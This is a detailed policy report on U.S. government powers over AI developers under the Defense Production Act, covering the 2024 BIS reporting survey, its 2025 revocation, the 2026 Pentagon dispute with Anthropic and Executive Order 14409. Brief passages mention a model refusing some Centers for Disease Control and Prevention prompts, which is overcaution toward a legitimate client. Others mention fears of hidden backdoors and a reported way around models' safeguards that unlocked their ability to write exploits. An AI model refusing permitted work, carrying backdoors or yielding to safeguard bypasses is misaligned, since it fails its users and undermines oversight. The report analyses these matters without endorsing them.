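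But *Loper Bright* has an exception that helps the government. The Court recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, and it mentioned "appropriate" as a word that can do so. Section 705 contains the phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". A judge would still have decided the Act's outer limits and whether BIS had reasoned sensibly within them, but would have left BIS considerable room to choose its questions.

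The Court also said that an agency's interpretation deserves more respect if the agency has held it consistently for a long time. BIS could have claimed that consistency for compulsory surveys in general, but it had no comparable history of requiring permanent reporting on product safety.

### Attempts to change the law

Republicans in Congress began by holding hearings. Nine days before Mace's hearing, a House Financial Services subcommittee held one on "Restoring National Security as the Focus" of the Act's renewal. Tucker (2024) testified there for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The article in The Hill called for Congress to tighten the Act's definitions or consider letting it lapse.

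Some senators wanted a new law authorizing oversight of advanced AI. In December 2024 a group led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models. Congress did not vote on it before the session ended in January.

The more direct response to the dispute came later, in the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. Its sponsors included members of both parties, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service records that the Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. In June its lead sponsor, Warren Davidson, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee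 Print 119–33* (2026) would make several changes to section 705:

- It would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", leaving only information that is "necessary".
- It would limit industry studies to information "essential" to performing them.
- It would prohibit demands for sensitive personal information.
- It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000.

The first change would matter most because it would remove the words that give BIS its best argument under *Loper Bright*. A company could then ask a court to decide whether the government really needed each answer. The ban on personal information could prevent BIS from asking some of the questions that safety organisations suggested in 2024, such as those about employees' background checks. The larger fine would give companies somewhat more reason to comply with requests made under the remaining powers.

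The amendment would also send every lawsuit over the Act to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which decided *Reich*. Opponents of a future AI survey could not then sue in a Texas court that they expected to be more sympathetic.

### Why nobody sued

Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit against the reporting requirement as of July 2024, and there is no public record of a later one. Americans for Prosperity announced a lawsuit in January 2024, but it sought only access to records. The companies have not explained why they did not sue.

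A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury. The loudest critics, think tanks and state attorneys general, would have struggled to show one because BIS had not sent them its survey. Only the developers that received it were clearly affected, and there were probably no more than 15 of them. Many had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. Suing over a questionnaire would have angered a government they wanted as a customer and drawn attention to information they wanted to keep secret.

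Complying was also cheap and legally safe. The Act protects a company from damages for following a rule or order under it, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Refusing was riskier, and few executives would want to test the consequences. When Representative William Timmons asked at Mace's hearing whether a company's chief executive or board members would go to jail for not reporting, none of the witnesses could tell him.

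Courts generally don't review a rule until the agency has finished it, and BIS had only proposed the permanent rule, so there was nothing to challenge yet. After Trump, who had promised to repeal the order, won the election in November 2024, a company that disliked the proposal could wait for him to take office in January.

### The strongest and weakest demands

If a company had sued, the court could have upheld some questions and struck out others.

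The questions about computing clusters were the easiest to defend under the Act. Where the clusters are and how much computing power they have is ordinary information about industrial capacity, which the government could use to decide whether the military would have enough computing power in a crisis. A one-time survey on that subject would have been very hard to challenge. Questions about who was training large models and who owned the weights were nearly as easy to defend, for the same reason.

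BIS could defend the security questions by pointing out that it had asked telephone companies about network security in 2011 and the C-17's suppliers about theirs in 2018. It could also argue that a foreign government that stole a model's weights would gain a capability the United States wanted to keep, or that an attacker who tampered with training could sabotage a product that defense suppliers relied on.

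The legal case for requiring red-team results was of middling strength. Tests of whether a model behaves reliably are relevant to anyone considering using it in a drone. Tests of whether it helps terrorists make a weapon are relevant to homeland security, which is part of the Act's definition of national defense, but BIS would have needed to explain how it would use the results under the Act. Buying vaccines or protective equipment through Title III would have been a good explanation, but preventing the model's release would not, because the Act gives the president no power to do that.

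The survey apparently also asked when a company would pause development and who decided whether to deploy a model. These questions were vulnerable to challenge for the same reason, because they concern a developer's judgment about its own product more than its capacity to supply anything. SIIA raised a version of this problem when it asked for "narrowly tailored" records.

The weakest part of the proposed rule was the demand for "other information" about safety and reliability every quarter, with no end date. Section 4.2(a) of the order did not require this information, BIS had not defined its scope, and of the rule's requirements it came closest to general supervision of a product. BIS could have dropped that category and still collected most of what it said it needed.

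## The revocation of January 2025 and what remained in force

President Trump ended the reporting requirement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking Executive Order 14110. Section 2 of Executive Order 14148, published eight days later (Federal Register, 2025), lists it as item (ggg) among the Biden orders and memoranda being revoked. Trump put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

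### The reasons Trump gave

Executive Order 14148 gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order. In its opening section, Trump accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", and gave diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy as the examples.

Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that he was removing policies that acted as "barriers to American AI innovation", and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The second reason has little to do with section 4.2 of Biden's order, which was about security, large computers and dangerous capabilities. The first fits a little better because reports take time to write, but BIS had estimated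 that the work would take one person about two weeks each quarter. Executive Order 14179 does not mention the Defense Production Act, compulsory reports or training thresholds.

Trump used stronger language that December in another AI order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He described the revocation as ending "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" and credited it to Executive Order 14179, although Executive Order 14148 had already revoked Biden's order.

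The revocation satisfied the Republicans in Congress and the state attorneys general who had said Biden was misusing the Act. Trade associations had mainly asked for fewer reports and clearer, narrower questions when they commented on the proposed rule, and the revocation went further than that. METR, the Center for AI Policy and other safety organisations lost a requirement they had supported and tried to strengthen.

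Neither of Trump's January orders adopts the critics' legal argument that section 705 is too narrow to cover AI developers. The government therefore gave up the reporting requirement without conceding that it lacked the power to impose one. That was convenient for the administration, which was threatening to use the Act against an AI company a year later.

### What ended

Biden's order had instructed the Commerce Department to use an existing power under the Defense Production Act. When Trump revoked the order, Commerce no longer had to require reports from developers and cluster owners, or to keep the technical conditions for reporting up to date. The interim thresholds and the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lost their legal effect. The revocation also ended the separate instruction to propose reporting rules for cloud providers with foreign customers.

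Little changed for the companies on 21 January. BIS had sent them one survey, a year earlier, and those that answered it had no further report due. Quarterly reporting was still only a proposal, so the revocation mostly spared them a future obligation.

BIS could in theory still have pursued a company that had ignored the 2024 survey, because the duty to answer came from section 705 and BIS's survey regulations, neither of which Trump had changed. But this was very unlikely, because Executive Order 14179 instructed agencies to look for ways to undo what they had done under Biden's order.

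### What stayed in force

Section 705 remained in force because a president cannot repeal a statute. Trump also did not revoke Executive Order 13603, which delegates the president's power to the Commerce Department. Obama signed that order in 2012, and all the orders on Trump's January list date from 2021 or later.

Both of Trump's January orders contain a standard clause preserving "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The clause gives BIS limited protection because Congress gave the section 705 power to the president, and BIS has it only because presidents have delegated it. If Trump had revoked Executive Order 13603 without replacing it, BIS could have had trouble showing that it still had any power to compel answers, even with the clause.

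The survey regulations in part 702 also stayed in place, and BIS still relies on them for other surveys. On a web page about its current surveys, BIS tells recipients that section 705 and part 702 require them to respond. According to a summary by Newsroom America, the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry.

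Commerce could therefore send AI developers another survey without a new executive order, as long as the Act remains in force. BIS could follow the same procedure as in 2024 and set its own threshold for which companies to include.

Under that procedure, BIS would have to check that the government did not already have adequate data. That was easy in January 2024, when officials knew very little about the companies' training runs. It could be harder now, because some developers voluntarily give the government access to their models, and a company could argue that officials already have what they need. That argument would be weak for questions about computing clusters or planned training runs, since access to a finished model reveals little about either.

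The legal doubts about the 2024 survey would also apply to a new one. A one-time survey would at least avoid the argument over whether a study can continue indefinitely.

The larger obstacle is political. BIS's leaders work for the president, and Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". An official could defend a survey of computing capacity as serving that policy, since the government cannot easily support an industry it has not measured. The White House would be less likely to approve compulsory questions about safety tests, because it had only recently stopped requiring companies to report them.

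### The unfinished rule

Two executive orders directed White House officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Executive Order 14148 told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review actions taken under all the revoked orders. Executive Order 14179 assigned the AI review to the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. These three advisers were to start immediately and identify any action that might be an obstacle to the new policy. The agency responsible would then have to suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed.

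BIS wrote its proposed rule of September 2024 to carry out section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, so the rule was an obvious candidate for the review ordered by Executive Order 14179. That order did not require the reviewers to publish their findings, which makes it harder to trace what happened to the rule.

BIS never finalised its proposed reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalised, though its summary is based on a copy from November 2024. The regulations themselves are better evidence, since part 702 still lacks the section the rule would have added.

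BIS does not appear to have published a notice withdrawing the proposal, but an agency can also abandon one by dropping it from its list of planned regulations. The difference matters little in practice because a proposed rule does not bind anyone. A later administration that wanted quarterly reports could try to finish the 2024 version, but it would have to replace much of the justification, because BIS took most of the required topics from the revoked order. It would also have to reconsider the thresholds, because the largest clusters have grown so much since 2024. Starting again with a new proposal would probably be safer.

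A final rule would have been harder to remove, because revoking an executive order does not cancel a regulation that an agency has issued under a statute. BIS would have needed to repeal section 702.7 separately, unless Congress had struck it down first. Until then, Executive Order 14179 would have required officials to give companies "all available exemptions", and BIS could have chosen not to send any questions, but companies would still have had a legal duty to file their notices, at least for a while. BIS had a little over three months between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration, which was not much time to answer detailed objections from both industry and safety organisations.

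### The survey answers

BIS has not publicly explained what it did with the answers to the January 2024 survey, or whether it wrote a report on them.

Neither of Trump's orders instructed BIS to delete the companies' answers or return them. The survey fell within the review because BIS conducted it under Biden's order, but little was left to suspend once companies had replied. Federal agencies generally need approval from the National Archives before they destroy records, so BIS most likely still has the answers.

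The companies' reports are probably of limited use to the government by now. They describe the models the companies were training in early 2024 and the companies' plans at the time, and both the models and the hardware have changed a great deal since. Some of the information, such as the locations of data centres, may still be sensitive. The confidentiality rule in section 705 did not depend on Biden's order, so the revocation did not weaken it.

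### A statute that keeps expiring

The Act has been a less reliable basis for reporting than these surviving powers suggest, because Congress has always given it an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed some or all of the Act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950. Recent renewals had been long, with one in 2014 lasting five years and the next lasting until 30 September 2025.

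Congress missed that last deadline, and most of the Act lapsed on 1 October 2025. It was the first lapse since a ten-month gap in 1990 and 1991. On 12 November the House took up the Senate's version of a large spending bill, as the Congressional Record (2025) shows, and Trump signed it that night. The law ended a government shutdown and revived the Act, but only until 30 January 2026. Two more extensions followed:

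| Law | New expiry date | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Spending law of November 2025 (P.L. 119-37) | 30 January 2026 | 79 days after a 43-day lapse |
| Annual defense law of December 2025 (P.L. 119-60) | 30 September 2026 | 8 months |
| Spending law of September 2026 (H.R. 6500) | 11 December 2026 | 72 days |

The most recent of these passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Section 2004 of the final text, printed in the Congressional Record for 1 September, replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and makes no other change to the Act.

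Congress had not passed another extension by the end of November. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that lawmakers had only a handful of working days left to agree on more funding. Senator Mike Rounds expected a stopgap lasting until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. Such a bill would be a natural place to extend the Act again, but Congress would have to include the extension specifically, as it did in September.

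A lapse in government funding does not by itself suspend the Act. Funding had lapsed twice in 2026, and the Act remained in force both times because the defense law had extended it to the end of September. In October 2025, and again this December, the deadlines for government funding and for the Act happened to coincide.

### What a lapse does to section 705

Four sections of the Act never expire. One protects companies from damages for following an order under the Act, and another lets them make voluntary agreements with the government to prepare for emergencies. A third covers the review of foreign investments, and the fourth prevents the president from using the Act to control wages or prices without approval from Congress. Section 705, which lets the president demand information from companies, is not among them, so the president loses that power when the Act lapses.

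According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies could not issue new priority contracts under Title I during the 2025 lapse, but existing ones continued because the expiry clause preserves any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" before the Act lapses. It is doubtful whether the clause would also preserve a company's duty to answer a survey it had already received. The government could argue that this duty is an "other obligation", but the words "entered into" fit a contract much better than a survey, which the government imposes without the company's agreement.

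If BIS had finished its quarterly reporting rule in early 2025 and kept it, companies would have owed a notice on 15 October 2025, two weeks into the lapse. The penalties for refusing are also in section 705, so a company that missed that deadline would probably have faced none. Congress could not have made the omission a crime afterwards, because the Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws.

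The next notice would have been due on 15 January 2026. If BIS had sent questions a week later, the companies' answers would have been due on 21 February, three weeks after the Act was then set to expire. Congress extended the Act before then, but a company planning its compliance in November 2025 could not have known it would. The same problem would arise this winter, because a notice would be due on 15 January 2027 and the Act currently expires on 11 December 2026.

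The rule against disclosing companies' answers is also part of section 705, so on a plain reading it lapsed along with the power to demand them. For those six weeks, the answers from 2024 depended for protection on BIS's own regulations and on other laws, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets. There is no sign that anyone disclosed the answers, but the lapse suggests that the trade associations had good reason to want additional protection under public records law.

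Short lapses matter less for one-time surveys than for regular reporting. BIS can send the survey letters a few weeks later or extend a deadline that falls in the gap. A 43-day interruption does little harm to a study that takes more than a year, but it can remove an entire quarter from a reporting system that depends on regular notices.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would renew the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2031, ending the run of short extensions. Warren Davidson introduced the bill on 25 February 2026 with four other members of the House. The bill's changes to the wording of section 705 would give BIS less freedom to choose its questions, and several other provisions would also affect a future AI survey.

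The bill would set up a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of agencies that now mainly reports on how the government uses Title I. The subcommittee would decide which technologies to cover after considering AI, biotechnology, cryptography and quantum computing, materials science, semiconductors, and space. It would study how the technologies it chose affect activities essential to national defense and how agencies and companies could use them. The Congressional Research Service does not describe any power for the subcommittee to demand information, so the subcommittee would presumably have to rely on agencies such as Commerce to send surveys. The bill could still help BIS justify a survey, because Congress would have named AI in the Act in order to study its effect on defense.

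The bill would also add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense. That would give BIS a more direct basis than the existing definition does for asking whether a model helps people develop biological weapons.

The maximum fine would rise tenfold, to $100,000, both for companies that refuse to answer and for officials who disclose confidential answers. Inflation explains only part of the increase, since $10,000 in 1992 is worth a little under $25,000 today. The higher fine could deter leaks more than refusals, because an individual official would have to pay it.

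The ban on demanding sensitive personal information could be broad, because it would cover information whose loss or disclosure could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. BIS could probably still ask how experienced a company's red-team testers were as a group, but it might have to avoid asking for their names or employment histories.

The bill would restrict Title I much more heavily. The House text would let the president use Title I's priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would have been relevant to the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in 2026, but it would not apply to surveys, so the president could still demand information under section 705 in peacetime without any such declaration.

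Although the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by 13 August. Three weeks later, Congress extended the existing Act by 72 days.

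## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI model, Claude, without the company's limits on military use. The Pentagon was almost certainly threatening to use Title I, which lets the government make a company accept its orders and fill them first. Anthropic might then have had to serve the Pentagon on terms it had already refused. Biden's order had relied on section 705, which lets the government demand information, so a company that answered a survey could still decide what to sell and on what terms.

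### The limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

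In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The court found that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years. This contradicts an allegation, mentioned by the American Security Project, a think tank, that Anthropic asked for limits only after the memo.

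Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It considered the limits essential to its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

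The Pentagon mainly argued that the military should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, the Pentagon had a practical reason to object, because a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on a supplier's approval by phone.

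Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. But before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use.

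### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security, and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Heck, and the government did not dispute it in court. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats on the day of the meeting.

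Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. Neither post mentioned the Act, but Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, and warned of civil and criminal consequences. An order under Title I would have been one way to force the company to comply.

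### What Title I could have required

The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) concluded that Hegseth probably meant Title I. It called the threat "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirement. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in one of its lawsuits.

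Agencies regularly use Title I's priority power to buy software and IT services. Using it for Claude would have given the Pentagon faster access to the same service other customers received. That would have been of little use in the dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms.

Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. These powers could have applied to Anthropic's terms, but they are largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

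The government could have ordered Anthropic to supply the existing model without the contract's two prohibitions, arguing that this was the same product under different terms. Anthropic would probably have replied that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

The Commerce Department's regulations gave Anthropic some support. A company may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were such terms, since every version of its Pentagon terms had included them. But the administration could have overridden both exceptions, because they apply only if Commerce does not direct otherwise.

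Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2024 LawAI paper that generally defended Biden's use of section 705, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

Facts that later came out in court strengthen the government's side of this argument. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Removing the limits would have changed the contract but not the software, which makes it harder to describe unrestricted Claude as a new product.

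**Retraining the model.** Anthropic also trains Claude to behave in certain ways, so the model might have declined some tasks even without the contractual limits. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If Claude had refused tasks from the Pentagon, the Pentagon might have wanted Anthropic to train those refusals out of the model.

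An order to do that would have been much harder to defend. Anthropic cannot update a finished model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, so a court could reasonably have seen the result as a new product. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally produce. But Baker thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, and it has not. The government's best reply would have been that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

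Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The government would have been in a stronger position against Anthropic, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on a general law about court orders. But Anthropic could have objected under the First Amendment that forced retraining would make it express values it rejected. Courts have not settled whether training a model is protected expression.

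Hegseth's demand concerned the terms of use, and there is no sign that he asked Anthropic to retrain Claude. The law firm Jones Walker went further than the evidence when it described the Pentagon's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic "redesign the safety architecture of its product".

Bullock expected that if the government issued an order, Anthropic would comply under protest, since refusal could be a crime, and immediately ask a court to block the order. Rozenshtein pointed out that the threat could work without a court victory if it frightened the company into agreeing, but Anthropic refused two days later.

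### The supply-chain-risk designation

The government used procurement law to exclude Anthropic and never invoked the Act against it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which concerns the military's national security systems, and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

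Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

In the California case, Anthropic provided unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government was more broadly concerned about future versions, which Anthropic could train differently. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

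A demand for information under section 705, with questions like those BIS proposed in 2024, could have helped the Pentagon investigate some of these concerns. The Secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available before using section 3252. The court found that the government's record did not explain which measures the Pentagon had considered.

The threat to use the Act also hurt the government in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that invoking the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, "rather than a threat to it", and treated this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It is hard to see why the Pentagon would want to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying it, although the military can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it.

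Two courts reached different results under the two statutes. On 27 August 2026 the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252. The court set aside the designation made under that section and issued a permanent injunction (Gellis and Masnick, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, so for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

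The appeals court's majority read the 2018 law to cover a company that might manipulate its product to deny the military a function, even with good intentions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation, according to Bot Mutiny. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to pressure AI companies without using Title I. Exclusion can cost a company a lot of business, but unlike Title I, it cannot force the company to supply anything. Neither ruling decided whether Title I could have forced Anthropic to change its terms or its model.

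### Did Biden's order make the threat easier?

Rozenshtein made the clearest argument for a connection, writing that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The company would have found it harder to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, because one administration had already used it to require information from AI developers. But the precedent did not make every demand lawful, since section 705 and Title I are separate powers.

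Biden's use of the Act to require reporting of AI training runs probably added little to the government's legal case. No court had ruled on the requirement, and Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind it. Title I already covered "services", and agencies were using it to buy software, so Anthropic would have struggled to argue that it excluded AI even if Biden had never used the Act. The harder questions were whether the government could rewrite a supplier's terms or demand a new product, and the 2023 order had no bearing on either.

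There is also no direct evidence that the Pentagon took the idea from Biden. The court's summary of Heck's account of the meeting does not mention Biden's order, and neither do Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The administration had condemned the order as an attempt to paralyse the industry, so citing it would have been awkward. News coverage treated the threat as a departure from past practice. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts considered this use of the law unprecedented.

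Lawyers in both administrations could have started from the statute or from Baker's earlier CSET paper on applying the Act to AI. A direct link is possible, but the threat can be explained without one.

Rozenshtein also found it ironic that Hegseth was threatening something far more coercive than the reporting requirement Republicans had called "overreach". The two positions can be partly reconciled, because many of those critics had objected that the Act was for producing things, not supervising technology, and an order to supply Claude would at least have concerned production. An order to retrain it would have been much closer to the supervision they had opposed.

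## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary government access in 2026

On 2 June 2026, a little over three months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order invites AI developers to show the government their models before release. Trump cited only his general authority as president, whereas Biden had cited the Defense Production Act in his 2023 order. General authority was enough because Trump's order gives instructions to officials and none to companies.

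Most of the order is about cyber defense. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that would help companies find software flaws and distribute patches. Some AI models can now find such flaws and write code to exploit them. If hospitals, banks and utilities can use a model like that before everyone else, they have a chance to fix their systems first.

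### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

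The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the work of building the system. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, through NIST, and the order does not mention BIS, which ran the 2024 survey.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The 30-day period precedes release to trusted partners, which can come earlier than public release, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so offering three days would still be consistent with the order.

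Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials can read section 3, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The group wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments, while agencies keep the final decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

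### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

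The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone with the method could use the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

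The legal basis was contestable. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But BIS had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a license requirement on these grounds that covered every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. As in 2023, the government was applying an older law to AI in a new way, but the effect was far more severe, because Section 705 could have required Anthropic to answer questions about Fable 5 but not to withdraw it.

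### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, yet an official said the White House was not obliged to "broadcast" the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

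What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people briefed on that meeting, whom Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited. They said the framework:

- defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either
- excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download
- requires secure storage during the review, limits on employees' access, and detailed logs of who uses the model
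- involves officials from across the administration in the review, not one office

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release rather than early versions. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

This exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because it spares smaller developers the cost and delay of a review.

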